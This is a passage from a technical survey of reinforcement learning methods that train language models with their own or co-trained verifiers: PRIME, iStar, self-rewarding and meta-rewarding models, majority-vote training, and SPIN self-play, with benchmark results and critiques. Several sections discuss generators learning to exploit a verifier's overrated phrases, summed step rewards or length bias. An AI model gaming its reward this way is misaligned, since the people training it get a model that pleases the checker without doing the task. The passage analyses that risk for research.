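A version of Math-Shepherd, a verifier trained on step labels from sampled continuations, reached 47.8% with the same problems and solutions. Three of the four implicit verifiers scored higher, while the fourth, KTO, did no better than the untrained model's raw probabilities. Collecting Math-Shepherd's labels and training it took 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Adding those step labels to the DPO version didn't help. However, the labels are noisy, and Yuan and colleagues caution against concluding that step labels are useless in general.

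The last column, which matters more for co-training, shows that the three best verifiers became much worse at solving problems. The losses depend only on ratios on the training texts, so a model can minimize them even if it can no longer write good solutions. This could be a serious problem if one set of weights had to serve as both generator and implicit verifier, but using separate copies avoids it.

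### How PRIME trains both models

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built a co-training method, PRIME, on this kind of verifier. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate worked solutions and then made three copies of it: a generator, a verifier and a frozen reference model. Since the verifier and the reference begin with the same weights, every token reward is zero at first, and the verifier has no influence until it has learned something. Each training step then goes as follows:

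1. The generator writes four answers to each of 256 questions, and an answer key or unit tests grade them.
2. The software keeps only questions of medium difficulty, judged by how many of the four answers are right. This also keeps the verifier's labels from being too one-sided.
3. The verifier and the reference model process each answer, and the software computes the token rewards.
4. The verifier takes a step on the cross-entropy loss, with σ(r(y)) as its estimate of the probability that the answer is right and the grade as the label.
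5. The generator takes a PPO-style step, using advantages that combine the grades with the token rewards.

In the four-token example, the total reward is −0.060, which means an estimated 48.5% chance that the answer is right. The answer is wrong, so the loss is 0.66, and the update makes those tokens less probable under the verifier.

The advantage of the token at position t is

A_t = [c(y) − mean of c for the other answers] + Σ_{s ≥ t} γ^(s−t) [r(y_s) − b]

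where c is the outside grade, b is the average token reward in the other answers to the same question, and γ is a discount factor that can reduce the weight of distant tokens. Suppose the four-token answer is one of the five earlier answers to 17 × 24. Two of the other four are right, so the first bracket is −0.5. With b = 0 and γ = 1, the advantages of the four tokens are about −0.56, −0.56, −0.50 and −0.50. As with the step rewards in *DeepSeekMath*, the correct "340" takes part of the blame for the later mistake. The effect is small here, but in a long solution the sum can include hundreds of later tokens.

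After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, against 36.9% for the same reinforcement learning algorithm with outside grades alone. PRIME scored 78.2% on MATH-500, against 73.2% with grades alone. Both methods scored 20.0% on AIME 2024, and PRIME's gain on LiveCodeBench was less than a point. Cui and colleagues emphasise a larger improvement of 15.1 points, but this compares the model after 592 steps with the model before any reinforcement learning, so it includes any improvement that the grades alone would have produced. PRIME also led by 3.7 points in longer runs of 800 steps and by about 4.4 points in runs with 16 answers per question. It improved results with REINFORCE, GRPO and PPO as well.

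PRIME reached the same training reward as the baseline, which used grades alone, in 40% as many steps. Each step took about 28% longer (680 seconds against 531), so the total time was roughly half. The verifier in *RL Tango* needs far more computation because it writes out its step judgments.

The running total of the token scores estimates how well an answer is going, so Cui and colleagues also tested it as a replacement for the extra network that PPO trains to predict the expected reward. In that role, it reduces noise in the updates without changing what the generator is rewarded for. Using the token scores as rewards worked much better, which suggests that PRIME's gains come from the additional guidance and not only from steadier updates.

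### Updating the implicit verifier during training

Cui and colleagues also replaced PRIME's untrained verifier with one trained beforehand on 500,000 extra examples written by Llama and Qwen models. They ran it both frozen and updated during training. To measure each verifier's accuracy, they paired right and wrong answers from the generator and checked whether the right one scored higher.

The frozen verifier's accuracy started high but fell steadily as the generator changed, while the updated verifiers became more accurate. The generator trained with the prepared verifier also did better when that verifier kept learning than when it was frozen.

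More surprisingly, the verifier with no prior training in scoring answers produced the best generator. Cui and colleagues suggest this is because it started from the same weights as the generator and learned only from the current generator's answers, so its training data always matched the texts it had to score. The verifier trained in advance had learned from other models' writing, and the harm from this mismatch apparently outweighed the benefit of the early training.

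The comparison probably understates the danger of a frozen verifier, because all the generators kept receiving outside grades, which limited how far a bad verifier could mislead them.

### Rewards for each step of an agent

An agent that shops on a website or solves a puzzle takes many actions before it learns whether it succeeded. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapted the log-ratio to such tasks in a method called iStar. They argue that token rewards are too fine-grained for long sequences of actions, because the noise from thousands of tokens makes training unstable. iStar therefore gives one reward to each step, which consists of the model's reasoning and the action that follows:

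r(a_t) = β log(π_φ(a_t | history) / π_old(a_t | history))

Here π_φ is the verifier, and π_old is the generator just before the current update. PRIME's reference model is frozen by default, but iStar's changes as the generator is trained. iStar's reward therefore pulls the generator towards the verifier and shrinks to zero as the generator's probabilities approach the verifier's.

The verifier trains with DPO's loss on pairs of complete attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed. To update the generator, iStar computes one advantage from the outcome of the whole attempt and another from the step rewards, normalises each across the group of attempts, and adds them, weighting the second by α. An agent that searches for the right product but buys the wrong size can then get credit for the search, even though the attempt failed.

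Liu and colleagues tested this on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy an item that fits an instruction, and on VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The figures are success rates averaged over three runs.

| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards only (RLOO) | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| PRIME | 81.5 | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| iStar with RLOO | 86.5 | 91.7 |

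GiGPO compares actions that different attempts took in exactly the same situation, so it needs no verifier. iStar leads GiGPO by 2.4 points on WebShop, but both methods' results varied enough between runs that the difference may be chance. Its lead on VisualSokoban is clearer. iStar's advantage over PRIME on WebShop supports scoring steps instead of tokens, but iStar also changes the reference model and the loss, which may explain part of the advantage.

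SOTOPIA, where agents pursue private social goals in conversation, has no answer key, so an attempt counts as successful for training if its goal-completion score is above 6 out of 10. iStar raised goal completion by up to 14% when the agent talked to a copy of itself and up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. GPT-4o also did the grading, so these gains are less certain than gains on a puzzle with fixed rules.

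### Do implicit verifiers generalise worse?

In all these methods, the verifier has to score texts it hasn't trained on. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit verifiers based on DPO's log-ratio with explicit ones, which use an added output layer. They trained both on the same human or AI preferences, using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new examples from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit verifier more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit verifier was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit verifier's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by up to 7%.

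This affected the models trained with them. Lin and colleagues took a small Gemma model already trained with DPO and trained it for two more rounds on its own answers, using either the explicit or the implicit verifier to rank the answers. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit verifier, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) ruled out one proposed explanation, that an implicit verifier might have to learn to solve a problem before it can check solutions. The reasoning was that raising an answer's score means making the model more likely to write it. But the model can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ equals β, the factor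 is about 2.7, so a model that finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts can become a perfect verifier and still find one less than three times in a billion.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, the implicit verifier told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit verifier. But it couldn't produce any valid routes.

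Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to wording instead. Suppose a verifier learns to prefer "I agree" to "I disagree". An implicit verifier does this by making "agree" more probable after "I", which takes probability away from other words that could stand there, including "concur". The score of "I concur" may fall even though it means the same thing. An explicit verifier computes its score from the hidden state at the end of the answer. If training changes only the output layer, an update changes the score of another answer by an amount proportional to

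⟨h_new, h_preferred − h_rejected⟩

where each h is a hidden state and the brackets denote the inner product, which is larger when two states point in similar directions. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so "I concur" gains along with "I agree".

Razin and colleagues produced this failure in a small experiment. They wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained an explicit and an implicit verifier to prefer agreement. Both were perfect on the original replies. On paraphrases, the explicit verifier was still perfect, but the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had taught it to prefer the wrong paraphrases.

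The results on ordinary preference data are less extreme. The table gives average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same mathematics dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Different mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
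| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit verifier does much worse when only the wording changes, but about as well or better when the subject changes. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for its 10-point lead when the test moves from chat to mathematics and code, but they say factors other than wording must be involved. The result also limits how far the conclusions of Lin and colleagues apply, since they worked mainly with chat and summaries and left reasoning and code for later. The two papers also disagree about new chat examples from the training dataset, where only Razin and colleagues found a clear gap. Differences in their models and training settings may explain this.

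The best reply to this objection is that a co-trained verifier doesn't have to handle unfamiliar wording for long. PRIME's verifier trains at every step on answers the generator has just written. In mathematics, Razin and colleagues found implicit and explicit verifiers equally accurate on texts like those in the training data. On a different mathematics dataset, the implicit verifier's accuracy was 51.5%, which suggests what could happen if an implicit verifier stopped learning while the generator's style changed. PRIME's verifier lost accuracy in this way when it was frozen. The explicit verifier in Cooper also failed when frozen, so the problem isn't specific to the log-ratio.

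This reply is weaker for open-ended requests, where the implicit verifier was 10 points less accurate even on familiar data, and where fresh labels are harder to get because no answer key exists. Razin and colleagues also found that explicit verifiers separate the scores of different answers more widely, which earlier theory links to faster reinforcement learning.

### Is a calculated score easier to exploit?

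A log-ratio always gives the same text the same score, as does an explicit verifier with an output layer. If either overrates a phrase, the generator benefits whenever it uses that phrase. A written judgment is randomly sampled, so it might catch the problem on some attempts. But reinforcement learning follows the average reward, so a written judge that overrates the phrase on average pushes the generator in the same direction, only with more noise.

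Adding up many scores creates a larger risk. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that when step rewards are imperfect, summing them accumulates their errors, and the generator can learn to produce steps that the verifier overrates. PURE, which the survey also covers, uses the lowest step reward instead of the sum. Every step up to and including the worst one receives that lowest value, and later steps receive no reward. If each token in the earlier example counted as a step, "340" and "+58" would both get −0.069, and adding well-rated text after the mistake would not increase the generator's reward.

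PRIME keeps the sum and relies on frequent updates to correct the verifier. The outside grade also helps, because it gives a right answer one point more than a wrong one. But the total token reward has no fixed limit unless γ discounts later tokens heavily. With β = 0.05, a 1,000-token answer whose tokens each have a ratio 5% above the baseline gets an extra 2.4 points, more than twice what it would gain by being right.

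## Self-rewarding: the model's own judgments as the reward

The verifiers in *RL Tango* and PRIME learn from answers graded with an answer key or a test. Self-rewarding designs have no such grades for new answers. They instead base the generator's reward on the model's written scores for its own answers, its confidence in them, or how often they agree with each other.

### One model that answers and scores

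The name comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). They started with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and first trained it on 3,200 requests with good human answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model write a short justification and a score out of five for answers that people had already ranked, then kept the judgments whose scores matched the human ranking.

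This supervised training counts as the first of three rounds. The second and third rounds use the model's own scores:

1. A language model writes new requests, imitating a few examples.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, giving up to one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the software averages the scores.
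4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a pair for DPO, unless their scores are equal.

In the main experiments, a fixed Llama 2-Chat model wrote the requests, so the model being trained produced only the answers and the scores. As in URPO, adding a point to every score gives the model no advantage, because DPO uses only the ranking.

On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% after the first round to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and the later models did better. But the average answer more than doubled in length over the same rounds, and language models tend to prefer long answers when judging, so length may explain part of the gain. Answers improved less in mathematics and reasoning than in other subjects,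 and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

The model also became a better judge. Before it saw any judging examples, its scores put two answers in the same order as people did 65.1% of the time. Most of the improvement came from the judging examples, which were based on human rankings and raised this to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-training then raised it to 80.4% and 81.7%. URPO's judging also depended on outside preference data.

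### Judging the judgments

Those last 3 points were a side effect, because the DPO pairs contain answers but no judgments. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* that this is why self-rewarding soon stalls. As the answers improve, the judge has to make finer distinctions between them. If the judge doesn't improve too, further training gains little or teaches the generator to exploit the judge's errors.

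The remedy gives the model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. In each round, the model writes seven answers to each request and judges each answer 11 times. The software selects the answer whose scores vary most, since the judge is least certain about it. The meta-judge then compares every pair of judgments of that answer, in both orders.

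The meta-judge may favour whichever judgment comes first, so the software gives less weight to wins in the favoured position. If 60% of wins go to the first judgment shown, a win in first position counts as 0.4 and a win in second position as 0.6. The software then scores each judgment by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the weighted wins. The judgments with the highest and lowest scores become a DPO pair, which trains the judging role directly.

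*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also limits the growth in answer length. Suppose the answers to a request score between 2.8 and 4.8, and the tolerance is 10% of that range, or 0.2 points. The method treats answers scoring at least 4.6 as equally good and picks the shortest as the preferred answer. The rejected answer is the longest one scoring 3.0 or less.

The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again after training on judging examples derived from human rankings. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Both methods used the length limit.

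| Round | Self-rewarding | With meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

Self-rewarding stalls in the fourth round, as Wu and colleagues predicted, while the model with the meta-judge keeps improving. But the evidence for the meta-judge depends heavily on that round, since the two methods were only 0.6 points apart in the third. The training also included pairs of judgments only in the first two rounds, so if better judging explains the result, its largest benefit came two rounds after that training ended.

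The meta-judge also needs checking, because it is the same model as the judge and can share its biases. Wu and colleagues found that it preferred longer judgments, much as the judge preferred longer answers, and they had to discard pairs in which the preferred judgment was too long. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists shared biases among the method's remaining problems, along with the computation it requires and its sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. Here, 11 judgments form 55 pairs, so comparing each pair in both orders takes 110 meta-judgments.

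### Comparing single steps in mathematics

Whole-answer scores are least reliable for long mathematical solutions. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's judgments with people's. On a scale up to 1, agreement was 0.32 when GPT-4o scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it chose the better of two next steps.

Their method therefore builds a solution one step at a time. The model writes six candidates for the next step and compares each with the other five. A candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the next step of the solution, and it forms a DPO pair with the lowest-scoring one. In the running example, the candidates after 17 × 20 = 340 might include 17 × 4 = 68 and 17 × 4 = 58. If the model prefers the correct line, the resulting pair targets the mistake and leaves the first line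 alone.

The model again learns from outside labels how to judge before self-training begins. Zhang and colleagues trained a step verifier on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, and used it to find pairs of good and bad steps. They then had OpenAI's o1 write judgments of these pairs and kept the judgments that agreed with the verifier.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen2.5-Math models, before and after three rounds of self-training.

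| Model and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, scoring whole answers | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| 7B, comparing steps | 51.3 | 55.7 |
| 72B, scoring whole answers | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| 72B, comparing steps | 55.9 | 60.6 |

Comparing steps worked better for both model sizes, but the averages overstate the improvement. Two of the six benchmarks are competitions with only 30 and 40 problems. For the larger model, solving eight more problems across those two accounts for about four fifths of the average gain, while accuracy on MATH rose by only one point.

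The judge didn't improve during self-training. Its accuracy on held-out pairs of steps fell from 92.8% to 92.2% for the small model and stayed at 95.6% for the large one. So the generator learned from a judge whose skill came almost entirely from its initial training on outside labels.

### Rewards from agreement and confidence

A model can also reward itself without writing any judgments, most commonly by majority vote. As shown earlier, on 17 × 24 the vote gives each wrong 398 an advantage of +0.82 and each correct 408 an advantage of −1.22, so the update makes 408 less likely. Once all five samples are 398, every advantage is zero, and the reward can no longer make 408 more likely.

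Taking more samples makes this worse. If each sample has a 40% chance of being the right answer, 408, and is otherwise 398, then 408 wins a vote among five samples 32% of the time, but a vote among 64 samples only about 4% of the time. If the chance of 408 is 60% instead, it wins the 64-sample vote over 90% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and does harm where it usually makes the same mistake.

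Rewards based on confidence have the same weakness. Suppose the reward is the log of the probability the model gives an answer, which is −0.92 for 408 and −0.51 for 398. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale, so these rewards become the same −1.22 and +0.82 as with the vote. INTUITOR, a reinforcement learning method described in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), uses a measure of the model's certainty as its reward. Real measures of this kind also depend on the wording of the whole solution, so they don't always agree with a vote.

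Voting can still give useful rewards when the pseudo-label is wrong, provided the wrong answers differ. Suppose the correct answer is 408 and the model's five answers are 398, 398, 408, 388 and 418. The vote picks 398, so it wrongly rewards both copies of 398 and wrongly gives 408 nothing. But it correctly gives 388 and 418 nothing, so two of the five rewards are right. *CoVerRL* uses this effect, known as a "lucky hit", to explain why rewards can be much more accurate than the pseudo-labels.

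### CoVerRL and the consensus trap

Training on majority votes gradually removes the lucky hits. The reward favours agreement, so the answers become more alike. When the majority is wrong, fewer wrong answers then differ from it and correctly go unrewarded. *CoVerRL* calls this the consensus trap. With Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), the standard method of training on majority votes, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80% on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, while the share of correct pseudo-labels stayed at around 70%.

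Discarding questions with a narrow majority helps only at first, because the model's answers soon agree on almost every question. CoVerRL therefore has the same model check the reasoning. The model writes 32 solutions to a question, and the software finds the majority answer. As the verifier, the model then judges up to eight of the solutions that reach this answer. If at most half of these judgments are positive, the software drops the question.

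On 17 × 24, a good verifier would reject the solutions ending in 398, and the question would be dropped. This prevents a harmful update but doesn't teach the generator that the answer is 408. If the verifier accepts 398, the error also affects the verifier's own training. The training labels mark the majority answer "correct" and the least frequent one "incorrect", so the model would learn to accept 398 and reject 408. The method depends on most majority answers being right, so that the verifier learns more from correct labels than from wrong ones.

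It also needs an equal number of judgments for each label. An earlier method, trained on votes without this balance, produced a verifier that rejected nearly everything. The verifier in *RL Tango* also came to reject nearly everything, but most of the solutions it judged were wrong. For its own case, *CoVerRL* instead suggests that the verifier learns much more about what wrong solutions look like because they vary widely, while solutions that reach the majority answer tend to resemble each other.

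GRPO also balances the training somewhat. If the verifier accepts an answer with probability p, the average push on its raw score is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). If it accepts majority answers 90% of the time and rare answers 60% of the time, the push is proportional to 0.30 for the majority answers and 0.49 for the rare ones, so training concentrates on the rare answers that the verifier still often fails to reject.

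The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. In the last column, the model checks its first answer and tries again if it judges the answer wrong.

| Model | TTRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

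On MATH-500, the largest model's accuracy at judging its own answers rose from 54.0% to 86.5% during training. The smallest model's verifier still caught only about half of the wrong answers by the end of training, up from 22%, and it discarded about 5% of the right ones.

Most of *CoVerRL*'s lead over TTRL depended on training the verifier. When *CoVerRL* left judging out of the training, the smallest model's first attempts averaged 33.4%, barely above TTRL. But part of the lead comes from a looser limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. With the standard limit, first attempts averaged 34.4%, and only about a third of the lead remained. TTRL collapsed with the looser limit, so greater stability may be one of the verifier's main benefits.

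### Using the verifier only when the vote is weak

Checking every vote may be unnecessary. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* compared labels chosen by a model's verifier with labels chosen by a vote. The verifier's labels were more accurate by up to about 5 points when the answers were widely split, and hardly more accurate otherwise. The study's method, TTRL-CoCoV, therefore depends on the majority answer's share of the samples:

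- If the share is at least 60%, the majority answer becomes the label for both the generator and the verifier.
- If the share is between 40% and 60%, the majority answer is the generator's label, and the verifier isn't used.
- If the share is below 40%, the verifier judges the five most common answers eight times each. The most common answer that it accepts more than half the time becomes the label, and if there is none, the software skips the question.

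Unlike CoVerRL, this method can replace a wrong majority answer. If 398 had 35% of the samples, 408 had 30%, and the verifier accepted only 408, then 408 would become the label. But in the running example 398 has exactly 60%, so the method would use it as the label and train the verifier to accept the wrong answer. CoVerRL was designed to catch this kind of confidently repeated mistake.

For questions with a large majority, the generator also gets a small bonus for solutions of unusual length that reach the majority answer. The bonus is meant to keep solutions varied. The table shows averages over six benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base.

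| Training | Correct per attempt | Correct at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 63.3 |
| TTRL | 32.7 | 51.3 |
| TTRL-CoCoV | 42.5 | 70.0 |
| GRPO with an answer key | 45.6 | 70.2 |

TTRL's results also show the consensus trap. Training slightly raised the model's accuracy on single attempts but made it much less likely to find a right answer in 16 attempts. TTRL-CoCoV avoided this drop and performed nearly as well as training with an answer key.

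In the study, freezing the verifier worsened results. On AIME 2025, single-attempt accuracy was 9.8% with the frozen verifier and 18.2% with an updated one, and the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts was 28.8% with the frozen verifier and 47.0% with the updated one. The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35%, while the updated verifier's fell.

This is strong evidence against a stale verifier, but a separate experiment suggests that the verifier wasn't the main source of the method's gains. With neither the verifier nor the length bonus, single-attempt accuracy averaged 35.8% on five benchmarks. Adding the verifier raised the average to 37.0%, and then adding the length bonus raised it to 42.3%. The study didn't test the bonus without a verifier, so the two may still work best together.

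### What the theory guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation for improvement over repeated rounds. Their reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model:

r_t(x, y) = log π_t(y | x)

where t is the number of the round. The new model maximises this reward minus a KL penalty, with the current model as the reference. From the formula for the best generator derived earlier, the ideal result of one round is

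π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

so each answer's probability is raised to a power and then rescaled. With β = 1, the power is 2. Starting from 40% for 408 and 60% for 398, the probability of 408 falls to 31% after one round, 16% after two and 4% after three.

Real training learns from a limited number of pairs, so it only approximates this result. The theorem bounds the error under three main assumptions:

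- The set of models that training can produce includes the ideal one.
- In every round and for every question, the model's most likely answer has a probability of at least c, which is above zero.
- The log-probability of that answer exceeds that of the runner-up by at least γ, also above zero.

Write y*_T for the final model's most likely answer after T rounds with n pairs each. If β is at most about 1/√n, then with high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

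P[π_T(y*_T | x) ≤ 1 − δ] ≲ (1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

The left side is the share of questions on which the model still gives its most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. κ_0 measures the model's initial uncertainty as the average of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely answer, which is about 1.67 in the example. The term containing κ_0 shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so initial uncertainty does little lasting harm. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can't reliably overcome a poor start, since in the worst case its failure rate is at least of order √(κ_0/n).

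The theorem guarantees confidence but not correctness, so a model that answers 398 with 99% probability satisfies it. The bound is also weak for long answers unless the model is extremely confident. If the most likely answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about 0.00003. Even if γ and δ were both 1, the bound would need about 38,000 pairs per round to rule out the model failing on every question.

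The proof doesn't cover written judgments. A model asked to score two answers can give the higher score to the one it was less likely to write. For example, it might write 398 more often than the correct answer but mark 398 wrong when asked to check the multiplication. The theorem would apply to such scores only if they ranked answers by the model's own probabilities. Fu and colleagues note that experiments with self-rewarding models show fast early gains followed by a plateau, as their theory predicts. But a judge that has stopped improving would produce the same pattern, and Meta-Rewarding is based on that explanation.

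### Sharpening and the generation–verification gap

A more general view is that self-rewarding "sharpens" a model by concentrating probability on answers it already rates highly. When the reward comes from votes or log-probabilities, a fully sharpened model always gives the answer it originally rated highest, so its accuracy equals the share of questions on which that answer was right. Any further gain has to come from training on one question improving the answers to others.

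Written judgments can do better, because the model's scores may contain information that its answer probabilities don't. The generation–verification gap measures how much better. In the earlier example, a verifier that accepts every 408 and a third of the 398s has a gap of 27 points. If training reproduced the accepted answers exactly, accuracy would rise from 40% to 67% in one round. With the same verifier, it would reach 86% after a second round and 95% after a third, and the gap would shrink each time. In this idealised case, the gap limits the gain from each round, and the final outcome depends on which answer the verifier accepts at a higher rate. If that were 398, accuracy would fall towards zero.

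Qi and colleagues measured how close this kind of training comes to training on true labels. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who does which from their statements. A program can generate any number of these puzzles, each with a single correct solution, and adding people makes them harder. They trained the models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight.

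One model wrote several solutions and judged each one repeatedly. A solution could be the preferred half of a DPO pair if its share of positive judgments was above a threshold, or the rejected half if its share of negative judgments was above the same threshold. Solutions in between were not used. In a second version, the model revised solutions it had judged wrong, and each pair consisted of a rejected solution and its accepted revision. The comparison run used the true solutions as labels.

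| Gemma 3 model | Untrained | Own judgments | With revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The column for the model's own judgments shows the best result from four thresholds. The smallest model gained almost nothing because its judgments were too noisy. The 4B model achieved 62% of the improvement that true labels allowed, or 72% with revision. The 12B model reached 87% with revision, so a capable model may depend much less on outside labels for puzzles like these.

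Qi and colleagues report that self-training usually falls 8 to 13 points short of training on true labels, but the 13-point figure comes from comparing one round of self-training with two rounds on true labels. With one round each, the 4B model fell short by 5.9 points. The 8-point figure is a fairer comparison. When the 4B model trained first on easy puzzles and then on harder ones, it reached 44.8% with its own judgments and 53.3% with true labels. More rounds on the easy puzzles had little effect, and the model was at 44.1% after the third. When the third round used true labels instead, the model reached 52.6%.

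The results also fit the sharpening view, since self-training raised accuracy on single attempts but hardly changed the chance of finding a right answer in 32 attempts. TTRL-CoCoV raised the chance of success in 16 attempts from 63.3% to 70.0% without labels. Sharpening could also explain this gain, because a model can improve on that measure without learning anything new. If a right answer has a probability of 2%, it appears at least once in 16 attempts 28% of the time, and raising its probability to 10% makes that 81%. The two results may also differ because TTRL-CoCoV rewarded variety and the puzzle experiments did not.

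The gains were smaller on ordinary mathematics. After training on its own judgments of 20,000 solutions to general reasoning problems, the 4B model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 but fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. Many of the training problems asked for proofs or scientific explanations, where a flawed argument can look convincing. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't reliably recognise such flaws. But they had no true labels for these problems, so they couldn't separate the effect of the verifier's errors from the effect of training on different kinds of questions.

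## Self-play: reward that depends on how another role performs

In self-play, one role's reward depends on how well another role performs, and the players start as copies of one model or are its past versions. Generative adversarial networks and prover–verifier games also have this kind of reward, but their players usually start as different models.

Self-play comes from board games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how programs surpassed human experts at Go and chess by playing against themselves. In Go, both players see every move and the rules determine the winner, so each game produces a reliable label without separate labeling work. Language tasks rarely have rules that do this. If one copy of a model outputs 408 and another outputs 398, some other check is needed to determine which is right.

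Beating an opponent also doesn't always mean getting better. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that only learns to beat its previous version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

### A model against its past self

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method that trains a language model against its previous version. SPIN needs only questions paired with good answers. In each round, the current model answers the questions, and the next model learns to tell those answers from the good ones.

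The derivation starts with two separate players. A scoring function f should give a higher score to an answer y from the data than to an answer y′ from π_t:

choose f to minimise E[ℓ(f(x, y) − f(x, y′))], with ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z))

A new generator π should then write answers that score well, without moving far from π_t:

choose π to maximise E[f(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_t)

As with any KL-penalised reward, the best π is proportional to π_t(y | x) exp(f(x, y)/β). SPIN merges the two problems by allowing only scoring functions of the form f = β log(π_θ/π_t), where π_θ is itself a language model. Putting this into the solution gives π_t × π_θ/π_t, which is just π_θ. The model that defines the best scoring function is therefore already the best generator, and one loss trains both:

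L(θ) = E[ℓ(β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_t(y | x)) − β log(π_θ(y′ | x)/π_t(y′ | x)))]

This is DPO's loss, with the dataset's answer as preferred, the model's own answer as rejected and the previous round's model as the reference. The preference labels are based only on where each answer came from, not on a comparison of quality. The verifier is implicit and becomes the next generator.

Training stops when the model matches the data. Then y and y′ come from the same distribution, so the average of f(x, y) − f(x, y′) is zero for every scoring function. Since ℓ is convex, the average loss can't fall below ℓ(0) ≈ 0.69. The unchanged model already achieves this value because all its log-ratios are zero. Chen and colleagues prove that if the model and the data differ, some value of β makes further improvement possible.

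They also derive the ideal result of one round:

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) × (p_data(y | x)/π_t(y | x))^(1/β)

Suppose 90% of the data's answers to 17 × 24 are 408, which is correct, and the rest are 398, while the model answers 408 only 40% of the time. With β = 2, the model's share of 408s rises to 71%, 82%, 87% and 88% over four rounds. The gains shrink, and the model ends up reproducing the data's errors too. If β is small, the model can overshoot. With β = 0.5, its share of 408s would jump to 99%, fall back to 40% and keep alternating. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that a larger β makes training more stable near the end.

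The SPIN experiment began with a 7-billion-parameter chat model already trained to imitate the answers in a dataset. Four rounds of SPIN on 50,000 of the dataset's questions raised the model's average over six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about 1 point together. Training the model further to imitate the same data added less than a point. Longer training within the first round didn't raise the score to the second round's level, which suggests that fresh answers from the updated model matter.

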